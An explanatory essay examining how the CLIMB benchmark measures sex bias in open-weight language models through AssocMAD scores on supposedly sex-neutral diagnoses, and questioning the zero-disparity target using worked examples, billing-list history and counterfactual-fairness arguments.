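# Zero disparity as the baseline for sex bias on sex-neutral diagnoses in open-weight language models

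## How is a model's association between a diagnosis and a sex measured?

Large language models learn from text in which some diseases are mentioned more often with women and others more often with men. Part of this pattern reflects real medical differences between the sexes, and part may come from stereotypes or from who happens to get written about. Clinicians have begun to use these models, so researchers test them for medical bias. One kind of test compares how strongly a model links a diagnosis with each sex. When a diagnosis is thought to have no link to sex, the testers may set the expected difference at zero and treat any other result as bias.

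In *CLIMB*, a benchmark (a fixed set of tests for comparing models), Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2024) applied that rule to nearly the whole United States catalogue of diagnoses. They devised a new measure of disparity for it, AssocMAD, and expect an unbiased model to score close to zero on any diagnosis without a sex link.

### What open weights make visible

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the trained weights for download. In *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology*, Nahm, Yin and colleagues (2026) prefer this term to "open-source" because the developers of most popular models withhold the training code and data that a fully open-source release would include. Their examples are Llama, from Meta, and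 Mistral, from the French company Mistral AI. Each is a model family, a set of models that one developer releases under one name in several sizes and versions. "Llama 2 13B", for example, is the 13-billion-parameter model in Llama's second generation. Other groups train some of these models further on medical text to produce medically adapted models.

A language model of any size takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A chatbot writes an answer by choosing one token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. The user sees only the chosen tokens, but someone who has the model's weights can read every probability, even for tokens that would be chosen only once in a million attempts.

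Access to a model's weights helps greatly in bias tests because the differences being measured can be tiny in absolute terms. Suppose that after some prompt a woman's name has a next-token probability of 0.0006 and a man's name 0.0004. A tester who could only read the model's answers would need about 100,000 of them to distinguish the gap from chance, and would then have a count of roughly 60 against 40. With the weights, the tester can compute both probabilities directly. Closed models rarely allow this, because companies typically offer them through a cloud interface and keep the weights private. *A review for navigating the trade-offs* points out that this makes bias harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues regard probability-based methods as unworkable for closed models such as ChatGPT, and all thirteen models in their study come from the Llama and Mistral families or are medical adaptations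 of them.

Hospitals can also run these models on their own machines. The usual reason is privacy, because a cloud service receives whatever the clinician types, and patient records fall under strict laws such as HIPAA in the United States and the GDPR in Europe. Nahm and colleagues add that vendors update closed models often and retire versions within months, so hospitals have to revalidate their tools, whereas a downloaded model doesn't change. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a university hospital in Brussels that built an open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, into its patient-record software. Over five months, 1,028 people used it, mostly to find information and to draft or summarise documents.

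*Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model*, which covers a German university hospital with 322 users, warns that local hosting places heavy demands on hardware, engineering and energy. In *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, a study of radiology reports, the open-weight models also did worse than the closed GPT-5.3 Chat. Most of the hospital use so far is clerical rather than diagnostic.

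### Association tests and task tests

Researchers can look for sex bias in such a model with a task test or an association test. A task test gives the model clinical work and checks whether the patient's sex changes the result. *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models* (Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz, 2025), for instance, varied the gender and ethnicity of the patients in clinical cases. CLIMB includes a task test in which the model lists diagnoses for a hospital patient, and the testers then change the patient's stated sex. An association test measures only how strongly the model connects a diagnosis with women or with men, without involving a patient or a clinical decision. The research literature calls bias found by a task test "extrinsic" and bias found by an association test "intrinsic".

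Patients care about diagnoses, but the second kind is still useful because, as Zhang and colleagues argue, a model's answers can look fair while the associations underneath are biased. In their example, a modern chatbot asked whether women are better at family work than men will probably reply that this is a stereotype, because its developers trained it to, but the training may leave a strong statistical link between women and family work in place. They compare this with people who hold egalitarian principles but have unconscious biases.

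The comparison goes back to the Implicit Association Test, which Anthony Greenwald and two fellow psychologists introduced in 1998. In the test, people sort words or pictures into categories as fast as they can. If someone sorts faster when women's names share a key with family words than when they share one with career words, the psychologists infer a stronger automatic association between women and family. In 2016 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan adapted the idea to word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Instead of reaction times, they measured how close the numbers for one set of words were to the numbers for another.

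Zhang and colleagues consider those distances unsuitable for recent models that generate text token by token, so they use next-token probability, as several groups did before them. In 2024, Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues devised a version for closed models that uses only prompts. These versions mainly keep the original test's layout, with groups of people on one side and attributes on the other. Probability is a different measure from the original test's reaction times, so talk of unconscious bias in models is best taken as an analogy.

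### From prompt to association score

CLIMB's association test begins with a short unfinished sentence:

"{diagnosis} is related to the name:"

The tester puts a diagnosis, such as "Essential (primary) hypertension", into a sentence that mentions neither sex nor ethnicity, then measures how probable various first names are as the continuation. Zhang and colleagues chose names over explicit words like "female" to keep the model "unconscious" of the bias under test. In other words, explicit words may trigger the cautious behaviour that developers train into chat models, and a first name alone is less likely to.

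CLIMB takes its names from New York City's *Popular Baby Names* (2020), a public dataset that the city compiles from birth registrations. It uses the five most popular names for each combination of sex and four ethnic categories (White, Black, Hispanic, and Asian and Pacific Islander), which gives forty names, twenty for each sex. According to the documentation of *nyc_babynames_df*, a packaged copy of the data for 2011 to 2021, the ethnic category is the mother's, and names are ranked separately within each year, sex and ethnic group. CLIMB therefore uses the names of recent babies in one city to represent patients of every age.

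Many names don't fit into a single token. The model's vocabulary may contain "Emma" whole but split "Aaliyah" into "Aal" and "iyah". The tester then multiplies the probability of "Aal" after the prompt by the probability of "iyah" after the prompt plus "Aal". If these were 0.0005 and 0.8, the probability of the whole name would be 0.0005 × 0.8 = 0.0004. Zhang and colleagues call this the joint probability of the sub-tokens.

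The association score for a group is then the plain average over its names. Write d for the diagnosis, g for the group and p₁ to pₙ for the probabilities of the group's n names after the prompt:

s(d, g) = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Because a group's score is an average of raw probabilities, one very likely name can account for most of it. If four names have a probability of 0.0001 each and the fifth has 0.0046, the group scores 0.001, and the fifth name contributes more than 90% of that.

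Zhang and colleagues used a catalogue with 94,739 diagnoses at its most detailed level. With 40 names for each diagnosis, this gives about 3.8 million name probabilities per model. They point out that they do not need significance tests for the choice of diagnoses because they covered the whole catalogue. However, this does not show how much the scores would change with other names or a different prompt wording.

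### AssocMAD

Eight association scores per diagnosis are too many to compare by eye, and AssocMAD reduces them to one number. The "MAD" stands for mean absolute deviation, a standard measure of spread: take the mean of some values, find how far each value lies from it, ignore the signs and average the distances. AssocMAD adds one step, dividing by the mean. If μ is the mean association score over all the groups, then

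AssocMAD(d) = the average over all groups g of |s(d, g) − μ| / μ

Zhang and colleagues divide by μ because the raw scores and distances can be extremely small. The result is relative, so scores of 0.0006 and 0.0004 give the same value as scores of 0.0000006 and 0.0000004, even though the model would hardly ever produce any of the names in the second case. A high AssocMAD therefore means that the groups' scores are far apart relative to μ, but it doesn't measure how often the model would produce a name in ordinary use.

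The tester computes this for every diagnosis and takes the plain average as the model's overall score. In CLIMB, sex-neutral diagnoses are the codes on neither the official female-only list nor the male-only list. A perfectly even model would score zero on these diagnoses.

For sex alone there is a simpler version. The tester averages all the female names, across the four ethnic categories, into one female score, does the same for the male names, and applies the formula to just those two groups. Call the two scores sF and sM. The mean is then

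μ = (sF + sM) / 2

and each score lies the same distance from it, namely |sF − sM| / 2. The average of two equal distances is that same distance, so only the division by μ remains, and the halves cancel:

sex-only AssocMAD = |sF − sM| / (sF + sM)

The measure is the gap between the two scores divided by their sum. It is zero when the scores are equal and reaches its maximum of 1 when one sex has all the probability.

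This example uses invented numbers and two names per sex instead of twenty. After the hypertension prompt, the model assigns a probability of 0.0008 to "Emma", 0.0004 to "Aaliyah", 0.0003 to "Liam" and 0.0005 to "Noah". The female score is (0.0008 + 0.0004) / 2 = 0.0006, and the male score is (0.0003 + 0.0005) / 2 = 0.0004. The sex-only AssocMAD is the gap between the scores divided by their sum, or 0.0002 / 0.0010 = 0.2.

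Swapping the two scores, so that the men's names lead by the same margin, again gives 0.2, because the absolute value removes the sign. A model that tilts every neutral diagnosis towards women can therefore have the same AssocMAD as one that tilts every diagnosis towards men, or one that tilts half each way. A signed sex disparity, (sF − sM) / (sF + sM), would keep the direction, giving +0.2 for the original scores and −0.2 for the swapped ones. CLIMB reports direction for diagnoses that only one sex can have, by counting how often the model favours the correct sex, but for neutral diagnoses it publishes only the unsigned figure.

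### Reading a score as a ratio

Most people will find an AssocMAD easier to understand as a ratio. If A is the sex-only score for one diagnosis, the larger of the two association scores is (1 + A) / (1 − A) times the smaller. When A is 0.2, the larger score is 1.5 times the smaller.

| Sex-only AssocMAD for one diagnosis | Larger score against smaller |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.12 | about 1.3 to 1 |
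| 0.20 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.33 | about 2 to 1 |
| 0.53 | about 3.3 to 1 |
| 0.80 | 9 to 1 |
| 1 | one sex has all the probability |

The table includes 0.12 and 0.53 because they are the lowest and highest sex-only scores that Zhang and colleagues report, for the medically adapted Meditron and for Llama 2 Chat 13B respectively. Each score is an average over many thousands of diagnoses, and the ratio between the probabilities for the two sexes rises steeply near the top of the scale, so the ratio for an average score may not match the ratio for any single diagnosis. For example, a score of 0.53 corresponds to a ratio of 3.3 to 1, but a model that scores 0.16 on half its diagnoses and 0.90 on the other half also averages 0.53, with ratios of about 1.4 to 1 and 19 to 1. Similarly, a model could average 0.12 by being exactly even on half the diagnoses and favoring one sex by about 1.6 to 1 on the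 rest. The ratios should therefore be used only to get a sense of a score's size.

The eight-group version has a maximum of 1.75, while the sex-only version has a maximum of 1, so their scores aren't directly comparable. The maximum occurs when one group has all the probability. With eight groups, the mean is then an eighth of that group's score, so that group is seven times the mean above the mean, and each of the other seven is one mean below it. These distances add up to 14 times the mean, so their average is 14 / 8 = 1.75 times the mean. With n groups, the maximum is 2(n − 1) / n. Llama 2 Chat 13B scores 1.09 on the eight-group version at the most detailed level of diagnosis, which is above the sex-only maximum.

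The two versions also measure different things. If a model puts all its probability on White names and splits it evenly between women's and men's names, its eight-group score is 1.5, close to the ceiling, but its sex-only score is zero. For any diagnosis, the sex-only score is never larger than the eight-group score, because merging groups can cancel differences between them but cannot create new ones. Using the eight-group score to measure sex bias therefore overstates the bias unless the two scores happen to be equal.

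### Adding up diagnosis codes

The diagnoses in CLIMB come from ICD-10-CM, the United States version of the international hierarchy of diagnosis codes. CLIMB scores each model at five levels of this hierarchy. It takes its task test from *CliBench* (Ma, Ye and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of clinical decisions. *CliBench* gives the number of entries at each level and traces one form of diabetes from the top level to the bottom.

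| Level | Entries | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Chapter | 21 | Endocrine, nutritional and metabolic diseases |
| 2. Block | 283 | Diabetes mellitus |
| 3. Category | 1,910 | Diabetes mellitus due to underlying condition |
| 4. Sub-category | 12,053 | The same, with hyperosmolarity |
| 5. Full code | 94,739 | The same, with hyperosmolarity and coma |

The official rules don't fit five levels exactly. Under the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), issued by two US federal health agencies, CMS and NCHS, a category has three characters, a subcategory has four or five, and a full code has three to seven. A category without subdivisions is itself a full code. The 2027 edition has "more than 74,000 codes" according to Unbound Medicine's *About ICD-10-CM Coding Guide*, about 20,000 fewer full codes than in the table. The larger figure may include headings that aren't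 valid for billing, but Ma and colleagues don't explain how they arrived at it.

Zhang and colleagues don't prompt the model with the name of a chapter or a block. To score a broader level, they add up the association scores of all the full codes beneath it, separately for each group of names, and put the sums into the AssocMAD formula. This has a consequence that is easy to miss. Take two codes from the same category, with invented scores:

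| | Female score | Male score | Sex-only AssocMAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code A | 0.0006 | 0.0004 | 0.2 |
| Code B | 0.0004 | 0.0006 | 0.2 |
| A and B added together | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0 |

The model scores 0.2 at the level of full codes but zero at the level of the category, because its lean towards women on one code cancels its lean towards men on the other. If the model had leaned the same way on both codes, the category would also have scored 0.2.

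Most of the published scores fall as the codes get broader. On the eight-group measure, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral Instruct v0.1 drops from 0.55 at full codes to 0.15 at chapters. Zhang and colleagues attribute this general pattern to the very broad coverage of the coarser levels. Broader coverage lowers the score because opposing differences between groups cancel when codes are combined. Llama 3 Instruct 8B drops only from 0.38 to 0.34, which suggests that it favours much the same groups of names whatever the diagnosis, whereas the groups the Mistral model favours must change a good deal from code to code.

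In Zhang and colleagues' results, Asclepius, a medically adapted version of Llama 2 7B, rises from 0.65 at full codes to 0.70 at chapters, although they write that all the models score lower at higher levels. Cancellation alone could not produce a rise. It probably happens because adding up raw probabilities gives the most weight to the codes after which the names are most probable, while the average at the full-code level counts every code equally. For example, suppose a code C scores 0.0090 for women and 0.0030 for men. Its AssocMAD is 0.5 and that of code A from the table is 0.2, so their average is 0.35. Adding the two codes' probabilities gives 0.0096 for women and 0.0034 for men, an AssocMAD of about 0.48, because code C's probabilities are much larger than code A's.

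Each level therefore weights conditions differently. At the bottom level, a condition that the catalogue divides into many codes counts many times. Essential hypertension has one code, I10, but some injuries have long runs of codes that differ only in a detail such as the seventh character. At the top level, every chapter counts equally, however many codes it contains.

The sex-only scores that Zhang and colleagues publish, including the 0.12 and the 0.53, are averages over all five levels, with no breakdown by level. A fifth of each score therefore comes from about twenty chapter totals, where differences have had the most opportunity to cancel out, and one chapter counts as much toward the score as more than 4,000 full codes.

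## Which diagnoses count as sex-neutral?

In CLIMB, Zhang and colleagues treat every diagnosis in the catalogue as sex-neutral unless it is on a list of 3,116 that only female patients can have or a list of 529 that only male patients can have. That leaves 94,739 − 3,116 − 529 = 91,094 codes, or 96% of the total. For example, the rule excludes tuberculosis of the cervix but includes high blood pressure and lupus.

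CLIMB's task test uses the same lists to sort its 199 hospital cases, all from patients recorded as white men. Of these cases, 23.6% include at least one sex-specific diagnosis and the rest count as sex-neutral, so a mistake in the lists can affect both of CLIMB's tests.

### Where the two lists come from

Zhang and colleagues describe the lists as part of ICD-10-CM and link to ICD10Data.com, a website for looking up codes. The lists very probably began as a way to catch billing errors. CMS, the agency that runs the US public insurance programme Medicare, checks hospital claims with a program called the Medicare Code Editor, and for years one of the checks was for a "sex conflict". The program's manual, CMS's *Definitions of Medicare Code Edits* (2022), has 58 pages of "Diagnoses for females only" and ten pages of "Diagnoses for males only". This page ratio of 5.8 to 1 is close to the 5.9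 to 1 ratio between CLIMB's two lists.

Medicare pays hospitals a rate per stay that depends on the patient's payment group. The program that assigns the group relies on details such as age, sex and diagnoses being accurate, so another program, the Code Editor, looks for mistakes first. For the Code Editor's age check, CMS's *Updates to the Publication 100-04 Claims Processing Manual* (2024) uses the examples of a 5-year-old with an enlarged prostate and a 78-year-old who gives birth. Both are clinically impossible, so CMS presumes that either the age or the diagnosis is wrong, and the hospital has to correct the claim. The sex check followed the same logic. Greenrain Health's *Alert 10007 (ICD-10-CM Gender Edits)*, which documents a similar check in claims software, gives the example of a male patient with a code for cancer of the vulva.

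Lists made for this purpose should be short and include only combinations of sex and diagnosis that are practically impossible, because every false alarm sends a valid claim back to a hospital. Lupus is unusual in men, for example, but that doesn't make a man's claim invalid.

Maternity codes probably explain why the female-only list is so much longer. RapidClaims' *ICD-10-CM coding rules*, a software company's reference page, counts 2,543 maternity codes in the Code Editor's age check. If all of these were also on the female-only list, about 570 other codes would remain, close to the 529 on the male-only list. The comparison is rough because the counts may come from different editions.

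### Are the lists still in force?

Medicare no longer uses the sex lists. The sex check predates ICD-10-CM billing. The edition of CMS's *Definitions of Medicare Code Edits* for October 2014 to September 2015 already included it, with code lists from the previous catalogue, ICD-9-CM. CMS switched the check off on 1 October 2024 and told its contractors to stop applying it to claims from any date. CMS's *Update to the Internet Only Manual (IOM) Publication (Pub.) 100-04 Chapter 3* (2025) repeats the instruction. According to RapidClaims, CMS has also stopped issuing the sex lists, although it still issues the age lists. Other insurers and software companies can still run their own sex checks.

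The billing decision doesn't make the old lists medically wrong, but they will go out of date. The *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026) from HFMA, an association for healthcare finance staff, reports 190 new diagnosis codes and 30 deletions taking effect in October 2026, for a total of 74,879 codes. A new code for an ovarian disease would not be on the old female-only list, so testers who updated the catalogue but kept the old lists would count the disease as sex-neutral and penalise a model for linking it to women.

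CLIMB may already have a version of this problem if the 20,000 or so extra entries in its catalogue are headings. The Code Editor returns any claim with an invalid code, such as a heading, so lists made for it did not need to include them. For instance, the heading above the codes for cancer of the vulva could have ended up in the neutral set unless Zhang and colleagues dealt with headings separately.

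The neutral set also contains entries that aren't diseases. CMS explains that codes beginning with V, W, X or Y describe the circumstances that caused an injury, not the injury itself. Other codes record social circumstances, such as Z59.02, "Unsheltered homelessness". Both sexes can be homeless, so this code counts as a sex-neutral diagnosis by elimination. But a model that associates homelessness with men doesn't clearly violate any medical standard.

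### Three meanings of "neutral"

"Sex-neutral diagnosis" may mean any of three things. In the table, P(D | female) is the probability that a female person has disease D, and "findings" are everything the clinician knows about the patient's symptoms and test results.

| Meaning | Condition | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible in both sexes | P(D \| female) and P(D \| male) are both above zero | Anatomy, or one confirmed case in each sex |
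| Equally common | P(D \| female) = P(D \| male) | Population data |
| Uninformative sex | P(D \| findings, female) = P(D \| findings, male) | Clinical data or judgement about a particular set of findings |

Any disease that is equally common in both sexes can occur in both, but a disease that can occur in both may still be nine times as common in one of them.

Whether a patient's sex is uninformative, by contrast, depends on the findings as well as the disease. Suppose that 30% of the men and 10% of the women who come to a clinic with a certain kind of joint pain have gout. A blood result that is three times as likely in people with gout as in people without it raises these probabilities to 56% and 25%, so sex still matters a great deal. If the clinician instead finds crystals in the joint fluid, and these are 1,000 times as likely in people with gout, the probabilities become 99.8% and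 99.1%. Sex then adds almost no information, although gout is still three times as common in these men as in these women.

A patient's sex can also be relevant to diagnosing a disease that is equally common in men and women. Suppose such a disease causes anaemia through slow bleeding in the gut. Heavy periods are another possible cause of anaemia in a woman of 35, so a doctor should treat the same blood count as weaker evidence for the disease in her than in a man of 35.

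CLIMB's lists can establish only that a diagnosis is possible in both sexes, and only where the lists are complete. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless make a much stronger claim, describing demographic-neutral diagnoses as those for which "demographic is not a causal factor". Haemophilia is a counterexample, because both men and women can have it but sex is clearly a causal factor. The genes responsible for its main forms are on the X chromosome, and most men have only one X chromosome, so they have no second copy to compensate for a faulty one.

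A disease can be equally common in both sexes even if sex affects who gets it. Hormones might protect women while some other difference between the sexes protects men, and the two effects could cancel out. A disease might also be more common in men only because more men work in the industry that causes it. Whether sex is then a causal factor depends on whether one counts causes that act through a person's job.

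For the task test as a whole, Zhang and colleagues expect models to be slightly sensitive to a patient's sex and ethnicity, because both are potential causal factors in diagnosis. But for cases without a listed sex-specific diagnosis, they expect changing the patient's sex to have no effect. These expectations are consistent only if sex never matters to a diagnosis outside the two lists.

Even "possible in both sexes" depends on what "sex" means in a record. A transgender man whose record lists him as male may have ovaries, so he can have a disease on the female-only list. Researchers have to choose a definition. An Oxford group, whose vignette study is described below, uses sex assigned at birth and notes that this leaves out intersex variation and later changes to sex markers.

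### How uneven the neutral set is

All the conditions in the next table can occur in both sexes, so they count as sex-neutral if only diagnoses limited to one sex are excluded. The ratios are rounded textbook figures rather than results from any one survey, and they vary with age, country and the definition of the disease.

| Condition | Approximate balance among patients |
| --- | --- |
| Haemophilia A | overwhelmingly male |
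| Systemic lupus erythematosus | 9 women to 1 man |
| Abdominal aortic aneurysm | 4 to 6 men to 1 woman |
| Osteoporosis | 4 women to 1 man |
| Gout | 2 to 4 men to 1 woman |
| Type 2 diabetes | slightly more men |
| Hypertension | close to equal |
| Ulcerative colitis | close to equal |

These differences are large on the AssocMAD scale. If a model's association scores matched the 9 to 1 ratio for lupus, its sex-only AssocMAD for lupus would be 0.8, above the 0.53 average of the most uneven model in CLIMB. Lupus clearly isn't neutral in the sense of being equally common in both sexes, but whether it needs a different target is a separate question.

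A ratio close to 1 can also hide differences between age groups. Hypertension is more common in men than in women among younger adults, and the gap closes or reverses in old age. A prompt that contains only the word "hypertension" gives no age, so responses to it can't distinguish a model that has learned this pattern from one that has learned nothing about sex and hypertension.

Zhang and colleagues don't estimate how many of the 91,094 neutral codes belong to skewed diseases. A few examples aren't enough to estimate this, and neither is a count of the skewed diseases, because a disease with many codes has more weight in the full-code average. Two of the skewed diseases in the table have many codes because ICD-10-CM divides chronic gout by cause, joint and side of the body, and osteoporosis with a fracture by bone and stage of treatment.

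### Cases written to make sex uninformative

An alternative is to have clinicians write each test case. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning by Large Language Models* (Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used 50 such patient descriptions, or vignettes, covering 44 specialties and subspecialties. Each one gives the patient's age, complaint, history, examination and test results in a fixed format. The clinicians drafted the vignettes independently, cross-checked them and used standard textbooks and guidelines to confirm that the initial diagnostic pathway should be the same for both sexes "given identical findings". They wrote new cases because published ones might have been in the models' training data. The researchers then used placeholders for sex and pronouns to produce male, female and neutral versions with the same clinical content.

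This selection is much stricter than CLIMB's. It is meant to pick cases where the patient's sex is uninformative, rather than diseases that are merely possible in both sexes. A vignette about gout could qualify if the findings were decisive enough. The standard suits a test in which a model suggests diagnoses for male and female versions of a vignette, because a clinician would have no reason to treat the two differently. However, it rests on the clinicians' judgement, and the methods section gives no rate of agreement between them. "Initial diagnostic pathway" is also a somewhat loose standard when the model has to rank five possible diagnoses, since sex could reasonably affect the fourth or fifth even if it didn't affect the first.

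Tsintsiper and colleagues also gave the models versions of the same vignettes with no stated sex, required them to guess "male" or "female", and compared the guesses with an expected 50:50 split. That baseline requires conditions that are equally common in both sexes, which the clinicians did not select for. If the findings establish an aortic aneurysm beyond doubt, sex adds nothing to the diagnosis, but most patients with those findings are still men. The models' uniform choice of "male" for the cardiology and urology cases is therefore hard to interpret.

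The prompt in CLIMB's association test contains a diagnosis but no patient, so it has no findings that could make sex uninformative. Tsintsiper and colleagues' meaning of "sex-neutral" therefore can't be applied to it directly. A list of sex-neutral diagnoses for such a test has to be based either on how common each disease is or on an argument that a model should ignore frequency.

Scale is the main advantage of CLIMB's method. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier tests relying on expert annotation or reference data covered few diagnoses. Clinicians can cross-check 50 vignettes, but writing one for each of 91,094 codes would be impractical.

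### What a defensible neutral list would need

For an association test, the most natural requirement is that a neutral disease be about equally common in women and men. Whoever compiles the list must choose a tolerance, such as 48% to 52% women among patients, and publish it with the population and years the figures cover. They must also choose between equal rates and equal numbers of patients. Suppose a disease affects 10% of both men and women over 90, and there are two women for every man at that age. The rates are equal, but two thirds of the patients are women.

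Finding no statistically significant sex difference isn't enough to show that a disease is neutral. If a hospital has ten patients with some rare condition and six are women, the difference from an even split could easily be due to chance. But the 95% confidence interval for the share of women runs from about 26% to 88%, so the data are also compatible with a disease that is several times as common in women. Narrowing the interval to two percentage points on either side would take about 2,400 patients, and many full codes are far too rare for that. Using the 1,910 categories instead would give more patients per group, but it would also merge conditions whose sex differences may run in opposite directions.

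Health records are a further complication because they count diagnoses rather than diseases. Tsintsiper and colleagues cite evidence that doctors recognise cardiovascular disease later in women, and that men are at a disadvantage when a condition is seen as a female one. Records could therefore show a sex difference in a disease that is equally common in both sexes, or hide a real difference. Population screening studies avoid some of this problem, but they exist for relatively few conditions. For the rest, clinicians would have to review the figures and judge which differences probably come from how doctors diagnose. Zhang and colleagues also say that domain experts need to examine specific cases by hand.

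The list of sex-neutral diagnoses should name the edition of ICD-10-CM it covers and leave out headings, causes of injury and social circumstances. Compiling it also requires separate lists of sex-specific diagnoses, because Medicare no longer maintains any. The maternity list in the age check could help catch new pregnancy codes, but not new codes for other sex-specific conditions.

Above all, diagnoses without good data should go into a separate "unknown" group. CLIMB's method puts them in the neutral set by default, which is how it gets 91,094 neutral codes. A list built on evidence would be far shorter, perhaps a few hundred common conditions, but a nonzero disparity on those conditions would be much easier to interpret.

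## Why should the target for these diagnoses be zero?

Even with a well-founded list of sex-neutral diagnoses, a tester still has to justify the target. Zhang and colleagues mostly take it as obvious. They expect an AssocMAD close to zero because sex isn't a causal factor in these diagnoses, and they don't spell out the steps in between. A fuller version of the argument might run like this:

1. Sex has no bearing on the diagnosis.
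2. A change of sex should therefore make no difference to how strongly a model associates a person with the diagnosis.
3. If a model still associates the diagnosis more with one sex, the difference comes from something other than the disease, such as the wording of the training text, a habit of writers or a stereotype.
4. A difference of that kind is a bias.

An unbiased model would then have a sex disparity of zero.

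Many of the diagnoses in CLIMB's neutral set, including lupus and haemophilia, are not sex-neutral, so the first step of the argument fails for them. We can test the rest of the argument with a disease that is equally common in women and men and in which sex plays no part.

A model could plausibly pick up a difference between the sexes from text alone. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which a phrase's grammatical form affects its gender associations. Across twelve models, phrases built on verbs leaned towards men by 0.39 standard deviations on average, while noun phrases for things leaned slightly towards women. ICD-10-CM has labels of both kinds, such as "Bitten by dog" and "Gout". Part of a model's disparity on a code could therefore come from the label's grammar, which has nothing to do with medicine.

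### Counterfactual fairness

The claim that a change of sex should change nothing has a well-known formal relative. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision about a person fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. In symbols, a predictor is counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷ(A ← a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A ← a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

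for every possible prediction y and every alternative value a′. Here A is the protected attribute, such as sex, and X is everything else on record about the person. Ŷ(A ← a′) is the prediction the person would have received if A had been a′. Both sides describe the same person, with the same record. Only the imagined value of A differs.

Working out the right-hand side takes three steps. Suppose the person is a man with anaemia. The analyst first uses his record to estimate the unobserved background factors, then sets his sex to female while keeping those factors fixed, and finally recalculates everything that depends on sex, including the prediction. If sex affects blood counts, the blood count changes too. This is more demanding than editing one word in his record because it requires a causal model of how sex affects everything else.

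Kusner and colleagues use the example of a car insurer to show why hiding the attribute isn't enough. In their example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of a certain race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than other people and have no more accidents. An insurer that charges more for red cars will overcharge people of that race, even if it never looks at race.

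*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) raises the difficulty that all such definitions require someone to choose which imagined worlds to compare. For example, they must decide whether the female counterpart of a male builder would also be a builder. If she had a different job, the diseases she was likely to get would also differ.

People who test language models usually avoid the question by changing only the text. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, write two versions of a prompt that differ only in the words for race or gender. They require the model's advice, assumptions and tone to have about the same distribution under both. The wording may differ, since an answer about a woman will say "she".

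Counterfactual fairness can also demand too much. Kusner and colleagues apply it even where the protected attribute affects the outcome. In one of their examples, belonging to a group makes people more likely to default on a loan, partly because prejudiced employers don't hire them. On this view, a fair lender shouldn't base decisions on that difference. The same rule would stop a diagnostic tool from using sex to assess the risk of haemophilia, which no doctor would want.

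Demir and colleagues deal with this by sorting their pairs of prompts before testing. An "invariant" pair should get the same answer to both prompts, a "dependent" pair should get different answers, and an "agnostic" pair allows either. A pair is dependent if, for instance, the attribute changes a health or risk assessment. Of the 1,144 pairs they made from HealthBench, a set of health conversations, 881 were invariant, 87 dependent and 176 agnostic. An AI model assigned the labels under a policy developed with experts, and Demir and colleagues admit that the labels are open to dispute. The pairs also mix race with gender, so the 77% invariant share is not an estimate for sex alone.

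The zero target treats all 91,094 neutral codes as already labelled invariant. A tester can't get that label from counterfactual fairness, which only defines what follows once the tester has good grounds for it.

### The practical case for zero

A target of zero is also easy to use. Zhang and colleagues list the scarcity of expert-annotated references among the main obstacles to testing clinical bias automatically. With a target of zero, a tester needs no reference and can score a rare code as easily as a common one. To use a target based on disease rates, the tester would need a sex ratio for each code and would have to choose a country, year and age group.

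A fixed target also avoids the errors that arise in health records when doctors recognise a disease more readily in one sex. Suppose a disease affects 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and doctors recognise 800 of the men's cases but only 600 of the women's. Men would then make up 57% of the recorded cases. A tester who based the target on those records would expect a disparity of 0.14 towards men, and would penalise a model that associated the disease equally with both sexes.

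These are good reasons to prefer zero when the disease is equally common in men and women, but they don't help to show that it is. If the true ratio were 800 men to 600 women and doctors recognised every case, zero would be the wrong target because the same records would be accurate.

### Independence is not the same as zero disparity

The argument has a gap even for a perfectly neutral disease. Its second step concerns what happens to the diagnosis when the sex changes, but CLIMB's association test does the reverse, giving the model a diagnosis and measuring the probabilities of women's and men's names.

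Let P(female | D) stand for the female share of the two association scores after a prompt about diagnosis D:

P(female | D) = sF / (sF + sM)

P(male | D) is 1 − P(female | D), and the signed sex disparity is P(female | D) − P(male | D). P(female) is the female share when the prompt gives no information about a diagnosis, so it measures the model's general preference between the two sets of names.

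If a change of sex makes no difference to the diagnosis, then

P(D | female) = P(D | male)

The overall probability P(D) is a weighted average of these two, so it equals both of them. Bayes' rule, which converts a probability in one direction into the other, gives

P(female | D) = P(D | female) × P(female) / P(D) = P(female)

This condition is independence. It means that hearing the diagnosis leaves the model's female share where it was. Zero disparity is a different condition:

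P(female | D) = P(male | D)

The two shares add up to 1, so each must be one half. A model can satisfy both conditions only if P(female) is also one half, which means it has no general preference for either sex.

Suppose a model favours men's names by 60 to 40 after every prompt, whether the prompt mentions hypertension, lupus or no disease at all. Then P(female | D) = P(female) = 0.4 for every diagnosis. Independence holds perfectly, and the model has learned no link whatever between any disease and either sex. Its sex-only AssocMAD is nevertheless

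|0.4 − 0.6| / (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.2

for every code and at every level of the catalogue, because differences that all point the same way never cancel. On CLIMB's published figures, this model would look more sex-biased than five of the thirteen real ones.

The opposite error is also possible. If the same model moved to 50:50 after "hypertension", it would score zero even though the word had shifted it towards women.

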